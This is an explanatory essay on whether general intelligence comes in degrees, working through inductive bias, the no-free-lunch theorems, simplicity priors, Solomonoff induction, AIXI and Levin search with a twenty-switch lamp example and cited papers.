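# General intelligence as a matter of degree: exploiting regularities and the cost of computation

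## What does it mean to say that intelligence comes in degrees?

General intelligence is a system's ability to do well at a wide variety of tasks, including ones its designers never had in mind. Researchers disagree about whether it is a quantity, like strength or speed, or a property that a system either has or lacks. The first view is old. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, which states that "varying kinds and degrees of intelligence" occur in people, many animals and some machines.

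The scale view goes further than McCarthy, because it also gives an account of what the degrees consist in. It makes three claims:

1. A learner performs well because it exploits regularities in its environment.
2. The fewer regularities it exploits, the more computation it needs, until success becomes infeasible.
3. General intelligence is therefore a position on a scale, set by the regularities a system exploits and the computation it spends.

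Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defend something close to the first two. They hold that better performance in machine learning requires assumptions about the class of problems, and that broad competence across arbitrary environments "has no reason to be computationally cheap". The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) comes nearer to the whole view. It describes a trade-off curve between specificity and generality, with different designs at different points and full generality at the "prohibitively expensive" end. Its main example is an agent with separate parts for its model of the world, its planner and its goal. Anyone can give this agent a new goal, but it has to plan afresh at every step. An agent trained on a single goal stores ready-made responses instead, so it needs much less computation to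 run but may be useless once the goal changes.

On the rival threshold view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and minds that have it differ in kind from minds that don't. Defenders of this view compare general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which a machine either has or lacks.

The "therefore" in the third claim needs care, because the fact that no mind is perfectly general does not alone establish a smooth scale. The article *general intelligence*, from the explanatory site Arbital, calls it the "continuum fallacy" to infer "there is no sharp jump in generality" from "there is no perfectly general intelligence". Someone could agree that generality takes computation and still expect a sharp jump at some point.

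### Twenty switches and a lamp

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an environment as a process that responds to an agent's actions with observations, each of which may depend on chance and on everything that has happened so far. A very simple example is a sealed box with 20 switches and one lamp, where the lamp depends only on the current positions of the switches. The learner, a program or a person with a notebook, sets the switches and records whether the lamp is on. Each switch has two positions, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, and the learner's task is to predict whether the lamp is on for each of them.

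A regularity, or structure, is a pattern in an environment that lets a learner predict or control part of it from other parts. Suppose the learner knows that the lamp lights when an odd number of switches in some fixed subset are up, but does not know which of the 1,048,576 possible subsets it is. The learner can test each of the 20 switches by putting it up and leaving the rest down. The lamp lights if that switch belongs to the subset and stays dark otherwise. After 20 tests, the learner can predict the remaining 1,048,556 settings without trying them. Fewer tests cannot be enough, because each test has two possible outcomes and 19 of them distinguish at most 524,288 subsets. If someone else picks the settings at random, the learner needs about 22 tests on average. Each result is then a linear equation in 20 unknowns, and the ordinary method of eliminating unknowns solves the system in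 a few thousand steps.

The learner might instead know that only three switches matter, but not which three or how. There are 1,140 ways to choose three switches out of 20. Three switches have eight combinations of positions, and a rule assigns "on" or "off" to each, which makes 2⁸ = 256 rules per triple and 291,840 candidates. Some are duplicates, because a rule that doesn't depend on one of its three switches appears under several triples, so there are 250,462 different rules. That is fewer than the number of parity rules, so the learner doesn't need much information. Around fifty random tests will usually single out the true rule. Any two different three-switch rules disagree on at least an eighth of all settings, so after 130 random tests the chance that any wrong rule survives is below one per cent, even in the worst case.

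The learner's work is to process the fifty results, one triple of switches at a time. For switches 1, 2 and 3, say, it sorts the results into eight groups according to the positions of those three. If any group contains both "on" and "off", no rule for that triple can be right, so the learner discards all 256 rules at once and moves on to the next triple. In the worst case it goes through all 1,140 triples, which takes 57,000 look-ups.

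A learner can look for single switches that tend to agree with the lamp, and this works for many rules. It fails if the rule is the parity of three switches, because under random tests each switch alone, and each pair, matches the lamp exactly half the time. The learner can't identify the right switches until it looks at all three together. A learner that assumes parity solves the same box with 20 tests and hardly any calculation. It needs less effort only because it exploits a regularity that the first learner ignores.

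Finally, suppose the learner knows nothing. Any assignment of "on" and "off" to the settings is possible, which gives 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that the rules consistent with a learner's observations split evenly over the possible answers at every untried input. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems. Even after 1,048,575 tests, the learner can only guess the answer for the last setting, so it has to try them all. At one test per second that takes 12 days, and with 40 switches it would take about 35,000 years.

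| What the learner assumes | Rules it must tell apart | Tests | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp shows the parity of some subset | 1,048,576 | 20, if it chooses them | almost none |
| Three switches matter | 250,462 | about 50 at random | a search through up to 1,140 triples |
| Nothing | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | storing the answers |

### When the assumption is false

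A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. The assumption of parity is strong, and the 20 tests save computation only if it is true.

Suppose the lamp actually lights when at least two of switches 3, 8 and 15 are up. The parity learner runs its 20 tests, each with a single switch up, and the lamp stays dark every time. The learner concludes that the subset is empty and that the lamp never lights. This conclusion fits all 20 observations, so the learner has no evidence of a mistake, but it is wrong for half of all settings, which is as bad as guessing.

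If the learner goes on to test more settings, chosen at random, its equations soon contradict one another, and it can work out that the lamp follows no parity rule. But it can't consider any other kind of rule. The best of its million candidates, such as "the lamp copies switch 3", are right for 75 per cent of settings, and no further testing or computing will improve on that. The learner that assumes three relevant switches solves the same box with about fifty tests, but it would fail if the lamp showed the parity of ten switches, because every three-switch rule would then be right exactly half the time.

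Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of the same symmetry. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and a learner has seen it send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But a cubic formula (with arithmetic that wraps around at 19) fits the three observations just as well and sends 0 to 9. The straight-line rule and the cubic belong to different families of 361 functions each. A learner confined to one family does well if the true function is in it and badly if the true function is in the other. Since the families are the same size, size gives no reason to prefer either, and the preference for the straight line must come from something other than the three observations.

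### Data and computation are separate costs

The three learners in the table need different amounts of data and computation. The learner that assumes parity needs little of either. The one that makes the three-switch assumption needs little data but has to search. The one that assumes nothing needs an enormous amount of data but only has to fill in a list of answers, which takes up 128 kilobytes. The second claim of the scale view, at least as it is usually put, therefore needs some repair. A learner that exploits fewer regularities does need more resources, but it may need more data, and then no amount of computation can make up for the missing tests, because computation can replace data only where there is a regularity to find.

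Some accounts of intelligence group all of an agent's resource limits together. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) treats intelligence as a trade-off between performance on the task and a constraint on the agent's resources, usually a limit on how complex the learned model may be. Majumdar counts computation, memory, number of samples, elapsed time and calls to outside tools separately, which is the approach preferred in the box.

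Any computer can finish the search in a moment when the box has 20 switches. If the box has 1,000 switches and ten of them matter, some ten thousand random tests contain enough information to identify a typical rule, and a record of them would take up little more than a megabyte. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten switches from 1,000, and a program that checked a billion of them every second would need some eight million years. With the same number of switches, the parity learner needs 1,000 tests and very little calculation. A problem is tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it grow slowly enough with its size to be practical, which theorists usually take to mean no faster than some fixed power of the size. Finding a parity rule is tractable in this sense, but trying every group of switches is not if the number that matter can grow with the size of the box.

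The amount of search also depends on whether the learner can choose its own settings. If it can, then once it has two settings that give different lamp readings, it can change half of the switches that differ between them, check the lamp, and repeat the process with whichever half contains the change in the reading. About ten tests will identify one switch that matters out of 1,000. The regularity is the same as before, but the learner can exploit it with far less search because it can intervene.

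Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, is the standard measure of how complicated a rule is, but it does not predict how much computation a learner needs to find the rule. Here the object is the full list of lamp readings, a string of 1,048,576 ones and zeros. If the lamp shows a parity, a short fixed program plus 20 bits to name the subset will print the entire string. For a three-switch rule, a short program plus 18 bits is enough. A typical string with no pattern needs a program about as long as the string itself, since fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore separates boxes with regularities from boxes without them. But three-switch rules take more work to find from random tests than parity rules do, even though their programs are slightly shorter.

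### Structure assumed and structure found

Each of the successful learners started with some built-in structure and discovered the rest. Built-in structure is a regularity that the learner's design assumes before it sees any data, such as "the lamp shows a parity". Discovered structure is a regularity that the learner finds from data or by computation, such as which switches belong to the subset. *General intelligence* illustrates the difference with an example from biology. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver is born with an instinct for building dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside. Humans also have plenty of built-in structure. The article points out that we learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier problem.

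This distinction matters because a learner can exploit more structure either by assuming more, which makes it narrower, or by finding more, which makes it broader. A learner that assumes more might have the rule "on when at least two of switches 3, 8 and 15 are up" built into its design. It needs no tests and no search, but it is right about exactly one box. A learner that finds more might collect fifty random results, try to fit a parity rule, and search through triples if the equations contradict each other. On the two-out-of-three box, the chance that some parity rule fits all fifty results by luck is about two in a million, so this learner will almost certainly notice that it has to switch methods. Both learners exploit a regularity that the plain parity learner misses.

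The broader learner can handle about 1.3 million rules. Its extra breadth requires almost no additional data, since the minimum number of tests goes from 20 to 21. But it needs more computation, because it has to run both procedures on some boxes.

Statements of the scale view often leave open whether a system's structure is built in or discovered. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, full flexibility requires a system to leave the structure of its problems unexploited. That is true of structure built into a system for one task, but not of structure the system finds as it goes, which is how the two-method learner gets its breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues more carefully separate knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. They expect that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, though the system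 will still gain from working on proteins alone. So a narrow system may have little built in. I think the most defensible version of the scale view, though not the only possible one, is that a learner with less built in needs more data and computation to discover structure, and its generality is the range of environments in which it has enough of both to do so.

Which of two systems is more general depends on which environments are counted. The parity learner is the more general of the two simple learners on a collection of parity boxes, but the less general on a collection of three-switch boxes. Majumdar concludes that a system is general only relative to a stated distribution of tasks and a stated budget. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) likewise defines only a comparison, in which one model is more general than another relative to a given set of tasks, with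 a threshold for adequate performance. The two-method learner does well on both collections of boxes if its budget covers the 57,000 look-ups. With a budget of only a few thousand steps, it could not finish searching the triples, so its second method would often not help on the three-switch boxes.

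## Why can no learner succeed without exploiting regularities?

Any comparison of generality depends on which environments it covers. Covering every possible environment and weighting them all equally may seem neutral, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners then get the same score. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved the version for supervised learning, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of others. He showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many labellings on which the first has the lower expected error as labellings on which the second does.

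The no-free-lunch result assumes a uniform average over all problems, so every way of assigning labels to the inputs is equally likely. It also assumes that only inputs outside the training data count towards the error, and that all wrong labels count equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the average error under these conditions as (k − 1)/k for k possible labels, whatever the algorithm and whichever inputs it has seen. That is one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten, the same as guessing at random.

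### A proof with sixteen rules

A box like the one with 20 switches, but with only two, has four settings. Each setting can turn the lamp on (1) or leave it off (0), so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Suppose a learner has tested three settings and must predict the fourth, in which both switches are up. There are eight possible sets of readings for the three tested settings, and each leaves exactly two rules, which differ only on the fourth setting.

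The table shows the predictions of three learners. One predicts whichever reading it has seen more often, one predicts whichever it has seen less often, and one assumes the lamp lights in an even number of the four settings.

| Readings so far | Rules that remain | Majority learner | Minority learner | Even-count learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0000, 0001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0010, 0011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
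| 010 | 0100, 0101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0110, 0111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1000, 1001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1010, 1011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1100, 1101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1110, 1111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, any prediction is right for exactly one of the two remaining rules. Every learner is therefore right for eight of the sixteen rules, however it makes its predictions, and tossing a coin gives the same average.

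The argument works for a box of any size. For any untested setting, each rule has a partner that differs from it only at that setting. The learner gets the same data under both rules, so it makes the same prediction for that setting, and the prediction is right under exactly one of them.

There are 256 possible learners for the two-switch box, because a learner makes one of two predictions for each of the eight possible sets of readings. Each learner is right about a different group of eight rules, so choosing a learner means choosing a group. If the lamp lights only when both switches are up, as in an AND circuit, the minority learner is the only one in the table that gets the fourth setting right.

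Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example to show that every way of guessing has the same average and spread of errors across the possible histories. On each of three mornings, a learner guesses whether its oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of guessing. Each way of guessing makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

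The side conditions matter. If tested settings counted too, a learner could score 87.5 per cent on average in the two-switch box just by remembering three readings and guessing the fourth. Other ways of scoring can also separate learners, as Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper. If the penalty is the square of the distance between the prediction and the truth, a learner that always answers "one half" gets a penalty of 0.25 for each untested setting, while one that commits to 0 or 1 gets 0.5 on average. But the first learner does better only by hedging, and it has no more information about the lamp than the others do.

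### The same result for search

An optimisation algorithm looks for a point with a high or low value rather than making predictions. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a finite set of points, each with a value from a finite set. At each step, the algorithm uses the values it has found so far to choose a point it has not yet visited. If all assignments of values to points are equally likely, every algorithm has the same probability of producing any given sequence of values. This is because, as in the table, all values remain equally probable at the next point, whatever the algorithm has seen. So an algorithm that climbs towards higher values is, on average, no better at finding a maximum than one that descends towards lower values.

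The result also holds for some smaller sets of functions. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that, when performance is averaged uniformly over a set, all search algorithms tie on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. The rules that light the lamp at exactly one setting form such a set, and with 20 switches, every search needs about 524,288 tests on average to find that setting. The set of parity rules isn't closed under permutation, because shuffling the readings of a parity rule almost always produces something that isn't a parity rule. A pattern that shuffling would destroy in this way is what counts as a regularity for a search algorithm.

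A learner can exploit a regularity that does not help a search. In the two-switch box, the eight rules that light the lamp in an even number of settings are closed under permutation, so no order of testing finds a lit setting sooner on average than any other. Yet a learner that knows the rule is one of those eight can predict the fourth reading from the other three without error.

Wolpert and Macready count only the number of distinct points visited and exclude clock time, so their theorems don't address the scale view's claim that exploiting fewer regularities takes more computation. The theorems do support its claim that a learner performs well by exploiting regularities. Even a learner with unlimited computing power scores one half in the uniform average.

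### What follows, and what does not

Therefore, no bias-free learner beats chance on average. A learner that beats chance on some collection of problems has a bias that suits those problems, and it does worse than chance on the rest. This holds even for the procedures scientists use to choose between learners. Cross-validation holds back part of the data and picks the learner that predicts it best, while "anti-cross-validation" picks the learner that predicts it worst. Each procedure, together with the learners it chooses between, is itself a learner, so the two tie in the uniform average. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is difficult to construct actual cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, though by the theorem there are as many of them as cases in which it loses.

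The theorem does not show that general intelligence is impossible in a world with structure, although some critics of artificial general intelligence have cited it to argue this. Lattimore and Hutter observe that, under the uniform assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier critique by Rao and colleagues, who say the assumption defines a universe "in which learning is impossible", so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well there.

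Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, and that using it doesn't require believing that problems are uniformly distributed. A non-uniform world could favour any algorithm, so pointing out that the real world isn't uniform isn't enough to answer him. He also compares algorithms across all possible probability distributions over problems, and finds that they again perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average repeats the disputed assumption, now about distributions instead of problems, because it treats all distributions alike without justification.

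The fact that the world has structure is not by itself a reason to prefer the majority learner, because a world full of AND circuits also has structure, and the minority learner does better there. Anyone who defends a particular learner has to describe the structure it relies on. But weighting all possible worlds equally is also an assumption about worlds, and it needs a defence as much as any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer a weaker statement that doesn't require averaging over worlds. For any learner whose conclusions depend on data alone, there is some situation in which it performs badly and another such learner performs well.

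### A prior that favours short programs

The most developed reply to the no free lunch theorem replaces its uniform distribution over functions with a different probability distribution, or prior, because almost all the functions in the uniform average are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove a version of the theorem showing that a classifier can do better than chance on random labels only to the extent that it has memorised them. If it encodes the labels in a thousand fewer bits than guessing would need, its program must be roughly a thousand bits long.

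Real data contain regularities. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but after they shuffled the data, the program could compress it only to 837 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 gigabytes after. These tests measure patterns in the inputs, but a learner needs patterns in the labels, so they also used small neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and data tables. In most cases, the compressed labels and the network together took up far less space than a plain list of the labels.

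A natural alternative to the uniform prior gives more weight to functions with short programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of program. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A prior of this general kind breaks the tie even in the two-switch box. Suppose "always off" and "always on" each have probability 1/4, and the other fourteen rules share the remaining half equally. The majority learner and the even-count learner are then each right 71 per cent of the time, while the minority learner is right 29 per cent of the time.

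Lattimore and Hutter prove that the same happens in general under a prior of this type introduced by Ray Solomonoff. If all but a fixed number of inputs are in the training data, and there are enough inputs in total, some algorithm has an average error below one half. The algorithm in their proof predicts 1 for the remaining inputs when every label so far has been 1. This works because, as the number of inputs grows, the rule "always 1" keeps a fixed share of the probability, while the share of any rule that breaks the pattern near the end shrinks towards zero. They call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only a small improvement on chance.

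If a learner chooses the simplest rule consistent with its training data, and that data is a small random sample of a large set of inputs, its error is at most about twice the length of the true rule in bits, divided by the number of training examples. For a 500-bit rule and 100,000 random tests of the 20-switch box, the bound is about 1 per cent, though constants of a few hundred bits could double it.

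A preference for simplicity has to be combined with an assumption about how the data arrive. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen inputs, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, where the label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight inputs sees eight zeros, concludes that the label is always 0, and gets every remaining input wrong. If a coin toss decides whether it sees each input, it will very probably find the right rule. The error bound also leaves out the computation needed to find the simplest consistent rule, and no program can find that rule in every case.

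Simplicity is much less useful for search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, show that under a prior favouring short programs some search algorithms outperform others, but the average number of tests needed to find a maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points. One reason is that a short program can simulate a given search algorithm on every possible function and output the one on which it performs worst, so every algorithm has a worst-case function that is simple. The growth may be very slow, since the constant of proportionality for an algorithm described in 100 bits could be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and Everitt and colleagues regard this bound as mainly of theoretical interest.

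The more intuitive reason is that some simple functions are hard for every algorithm. If the lamp in the 20-switch box lights at only one setting, its rule is about as short as a parity rule. Predicting the lamp is almost trivial, because a learner that always answers "off" is wrong for only about one in a million settings. But the rule's short description doesn't help a search find the setting that lights the lamp, which takes about half a million tests on average.

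### Learners that take their bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the theorem without assuming anything about the world as a whole. They point out that many standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user considers worth trying. The user supplies a bias each time by choosing the model, so the algorithm has no fixed bias that needs justifying. It can be expected to do well relative to that model.

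Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training data, meets this standard. With n random examples and N hypotheses, its expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most √(ln N / (2n)). Suppose the user of the 20-switch box supplies the 250,462 rules that depend on at most three switches. After 10,000 random tests, the algorithm's expected error is within 2.5 percentage points of the best rule's error, no matter how the lamp works. An algorithm that picked the hypothesis with the most mistakes would approach the worst rule's error. So there is a sound reason to prefer minimising mistakes to maximising them, despite the no-free-lunch theorem.

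But if the lamp shows the parity of ten switches, the best three-switch rule is wrong half the time, and coming within 2.5 points of it is useless. An algorithm combined with a particular model is itself a learner that depends on data alone, so the theorem applies to the combination. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. The choice of model still needs a justification, which they think leads back to the problem of induction, or why past patterns should guide the future. Their argument makes clear where the bias comes in, but a learner that had to work unaided in many environments would still need some way to choose its own models.

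A learner could choose among models by cross-validation, which takes surprisingly little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 held-back examples would be enough to select among 100 million models. With a probability of more than 99 per cent, the chosen model's error on new data would exceed its error on the held-back examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of models. They call the procedure impractical, and the obvious difficulty is training 100 million models.

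### One preference for many kinds of data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that simplicity is common to most kinds of real data, so a single learner that can represent many functions but prefers simple ones can learn from a wide range of it. If different kinds of data had nothing in common, a broad learner would need many separate biases.

In one test, they trained a small convolutional network on tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Convolutional networks are designed for images and assume that nearby pixels are related. Here each column of a table became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The network still predicted well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed came close to its actual error, which suggests that the network's preference for simple functions explains most of its success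 and its assumption about neighbouring pixels explains rather little.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2023 paper, tests the idea against the theorem. It considers the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Every learner's error, averaged over all these functions, is one half. On the simpler functions, however, a deep network and a learner that rejects any hypothesis above a complexity limit both do better than chance.

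Language models are a less clear-cut case. Goldblum and colleagues had versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate sequences of 100 binary symbols, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The average was 98.36 for random sequences, about 98.00 for untrained models with random settings, and between 60.81 (the smallest model) and 46.34 (the largest) for trained ones. With 100,000 sequences per model, the difference between untrained models and pure chance is statistically beyond doubt, but it is tiny. Nearly all of the preference for simple sequences came from training on text, so in the terms used here it is mostly discovered structure. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the design of these models builds in a strong preference for simplicity.

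In a final experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one learner could replace two specialised ones. GoogLeNet is a fairly small image network that does well on small collections of pictures, and ViT-B/16 is a larger one that needs a lot of data. They blended the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small collections, and ImageNet is a large one.

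| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, preferring GoogLeNet | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The blend matches the better network on two collections and falls three points short of it on the third. All three contain photographs, so the result concerns breadth across amounts of data rather than subjects. Like the learner that tries both parity and three-switch rules, the blend uses more computation to gain breadth, because it has to train and run both networks.

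### Does a preference for simplicity count?

Wolpert argues that arguments from short programs simply assume a particular prior. Lattimore and Hutter agree that simplicity is a bias, but call it a universal one because it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another. These positions are compatible. A short program that produces all the lamp's readings is a regularity, since a learner can use it to predict settings it has not tested. A learner that prefers short programs assumes that some such pattern exists and uses the data to find out which one. When the readings are noise, the assumption is false and the learner does no better than chance.

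One objection is that "short" depends on the programming language. If a language had one-word commands for the rules the minority learner favours, those rules would be the simple ones. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can matter a good deal in small problems, but they expect the effect to disappear beyond about a thousand inputs for any natural choice. Deciding which languages count as natural introduces some of the bias, though probably not much of it for a box with a million settings.

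The other worry is that the claim becomes trivial. If every predictable environment counts as regular, then a learner needs regularities to predict by definition. The claim still rules out a learner that succeeds by intelligence alone, without any assumptions, but it rules out too little to show that breadth takes a lot of computation.

Whether a preference for simple rules is a strong assumption depends on how one counts. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules for the 20-switch box have programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so a learner that considers only these has excluded almost all rules. Yet they include the parity rules, the three-switch rules and almost any other rule that a person could write down on a page. In that sense the assumption is weak, and the amount of data required is still manageable. A rule that is wrong about more than 1 per cent of settings has less than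 a 99 per cent chance of surviving each random test. After about 70,000 tests, or 7 per cent of the box's settings, the chance that any such rule under 1,000 bits still fits all the results is below 1 per cent. A learner that assumes three relevant switches needs at most 130 tests for the same confidence.

So the theorem alone does not imply a steep trade-off between breadth and performance. A learner can give up nearly all of its specific assumptions, keep a general preference for simplicity, and still predict well from a small part of the data. But it can't test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs one after another, so any steep trade-off would probably come from limits on computation.

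## How fast does the cost of computation rise when a learner assumes less?

The computation needed to find the right program depends on how much a learner assumes beyond a preference for short programs. In the extreme case, a learner assumes only that some program, of any length, generates what it observes.

### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s as follows:

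1. Take every program that a universal computer can run.
2. Give a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ.
3. Discard all programs whose output does not begin with the symbols observed so far.
4. Predict a 1 with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next symbol is 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs match it. One has 12 bits and prints 01 forever, while the other has 20 bits and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, so the method predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability 256/257. In fact, infinitely many programs match the sequence, but the short ones still carry most of the weight.

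*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) bounds the method's total error. The error at each step is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability the method gave to the symbol that came next. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, these errors add up to at most about 0.35K over the whole infinite sequence. So if a 500-bit program generates the sequence, the method gives the true next symbol a probability below one half at most 693 times.

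No computer can carry out the third step, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approximate the step by running all programs for a while, adding up the weights of those that have printed the right symbols, and then running them for longer. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a version of Solomonoff's predictor is "limit computable", which means that such estimates eventually settle on the right answer, although the computer can't determine when they have.

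### From prediction to action

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the method to an agent that chooses an action in each cycle and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The candidate programs now describe environments, so they take actions as input and print observations and rewards. As before, AIXI weights the programs by length and discards those that contradict its history. For every possible plan, it then calculates the total reward up to some horizon under each surviving program and averages these totals by weight. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

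A plan can depend on what happens along the way, so AIXI explores when doing so raises its expected total reward. Suppose it has ten cycles left and two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.3 each time under all surviving programs. Lever B always gives 0 under a 10-bit program and always gives 1 under a 12-bit program, so the weights are four to one against lever B. Pulling A every time yields 3. Pulling B once, and then staying with whichever lever is better, yields 10 with probability 0.2 and 2.7 with probability 0.8, which averages 4.16, so AIXI tries lever B.

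AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff induction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't limit computable, so no process of successive approximation is guaranteed to settle on its actions. The paper also constructs an agent that is limit computable because it accepts an expected reward within a small margin of the best.

Hutter's remedy was to limit the programs. In his first attempt, the learner considered only environment programs of at most l bits that run in at most t steps, and planned by brute force. This takes about 2ˡ times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single known environment, where two actions, two possible observations and a horizon of 20 cycles already give about 10¹² possible futures. Hutter calls the result practically useless for chess, because it is guaranteed to beat only players that plan by brute force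 in the same way, and those players play very poorly in any reasonable amount of time.

AIXItl, the version he settled on, searches through complete agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program of at most l bits that, within t steps per cycle, proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. Before starting, AIXItl lists all strings up to a chosen length and keeps those that prove some candidate never overestimates its reward. In every cycle it runs all the candidates with such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate. There can be about 2ˡ candidates, and each runs for up to t steps, so a cycle takes time of order t·2ˡ.

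By this measure of provable reward, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the limits that has a short enough proof. The comparison excludes agents that act well but have no such proof. With l = 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and t = one million steps, a single cycle takes some 10³⁶ steps, or 40 billion years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The proof search beforehand would typically take longer still, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, which are usually much longer than the programs.

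### Levin search

The factor 2ˡ also appears in a simpler setting, the universal search that Leonid Levin described in 1973. It is for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a large number or finding a rule that fits a table of lamp readings. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each l-bit program 2⁻ˡ of the total time. These shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

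Suppose some program of l bits would find and check the answer in t steps. The program, l and t need not be known in advance. The program gets one step in every 2ˡ, so it finishes after about 2ˡ·t steps of the whole search. In practice the search works in rounds with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and restarts every program in each round. The program succeeds in the first round whose budget reaches 2ˡ·t. That budget is less than twice 2ˡ·t, and the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last one, so the total is below 4·2ˡ·t.

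A program takes twice as long to find if it takes twice as long to run or if it is one bit longer. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, shows that even a cleverer search can't make the slowdown polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve.

The proof uses the fact that every solvable logic puzzle has a program with its answer written into it. This program is about as long as the puzzle and runs almost instantly. If the slowdown were polynomial in program length, the universal search would solve every such puzzle in polynomial time. The proof doesn't rule out a slowdown that grows more slowly than 2ˡ but faster than any polynomial, so the doubling per bit in Levin's method is not a proven minimum.

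### What a bit of structure is worth

The length of a program depends on the language. A program for solving parity boxes might take hundreds of bits in a bare language, but only a few in a language with a command for eliminating unknowns from linear equations. Adding that command builds in structure. Any assumption that doubles the right program's share of the search time has the same effect as shortening that program by one bit.

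The table assumes a program that runs for a million steps and a computer that performs a billion steps per second. It leaves out the factor of up to four from working in rounds.

| Bits the search must find | Steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 37 million years |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 36,000 years |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 35 years |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 17 minutes |

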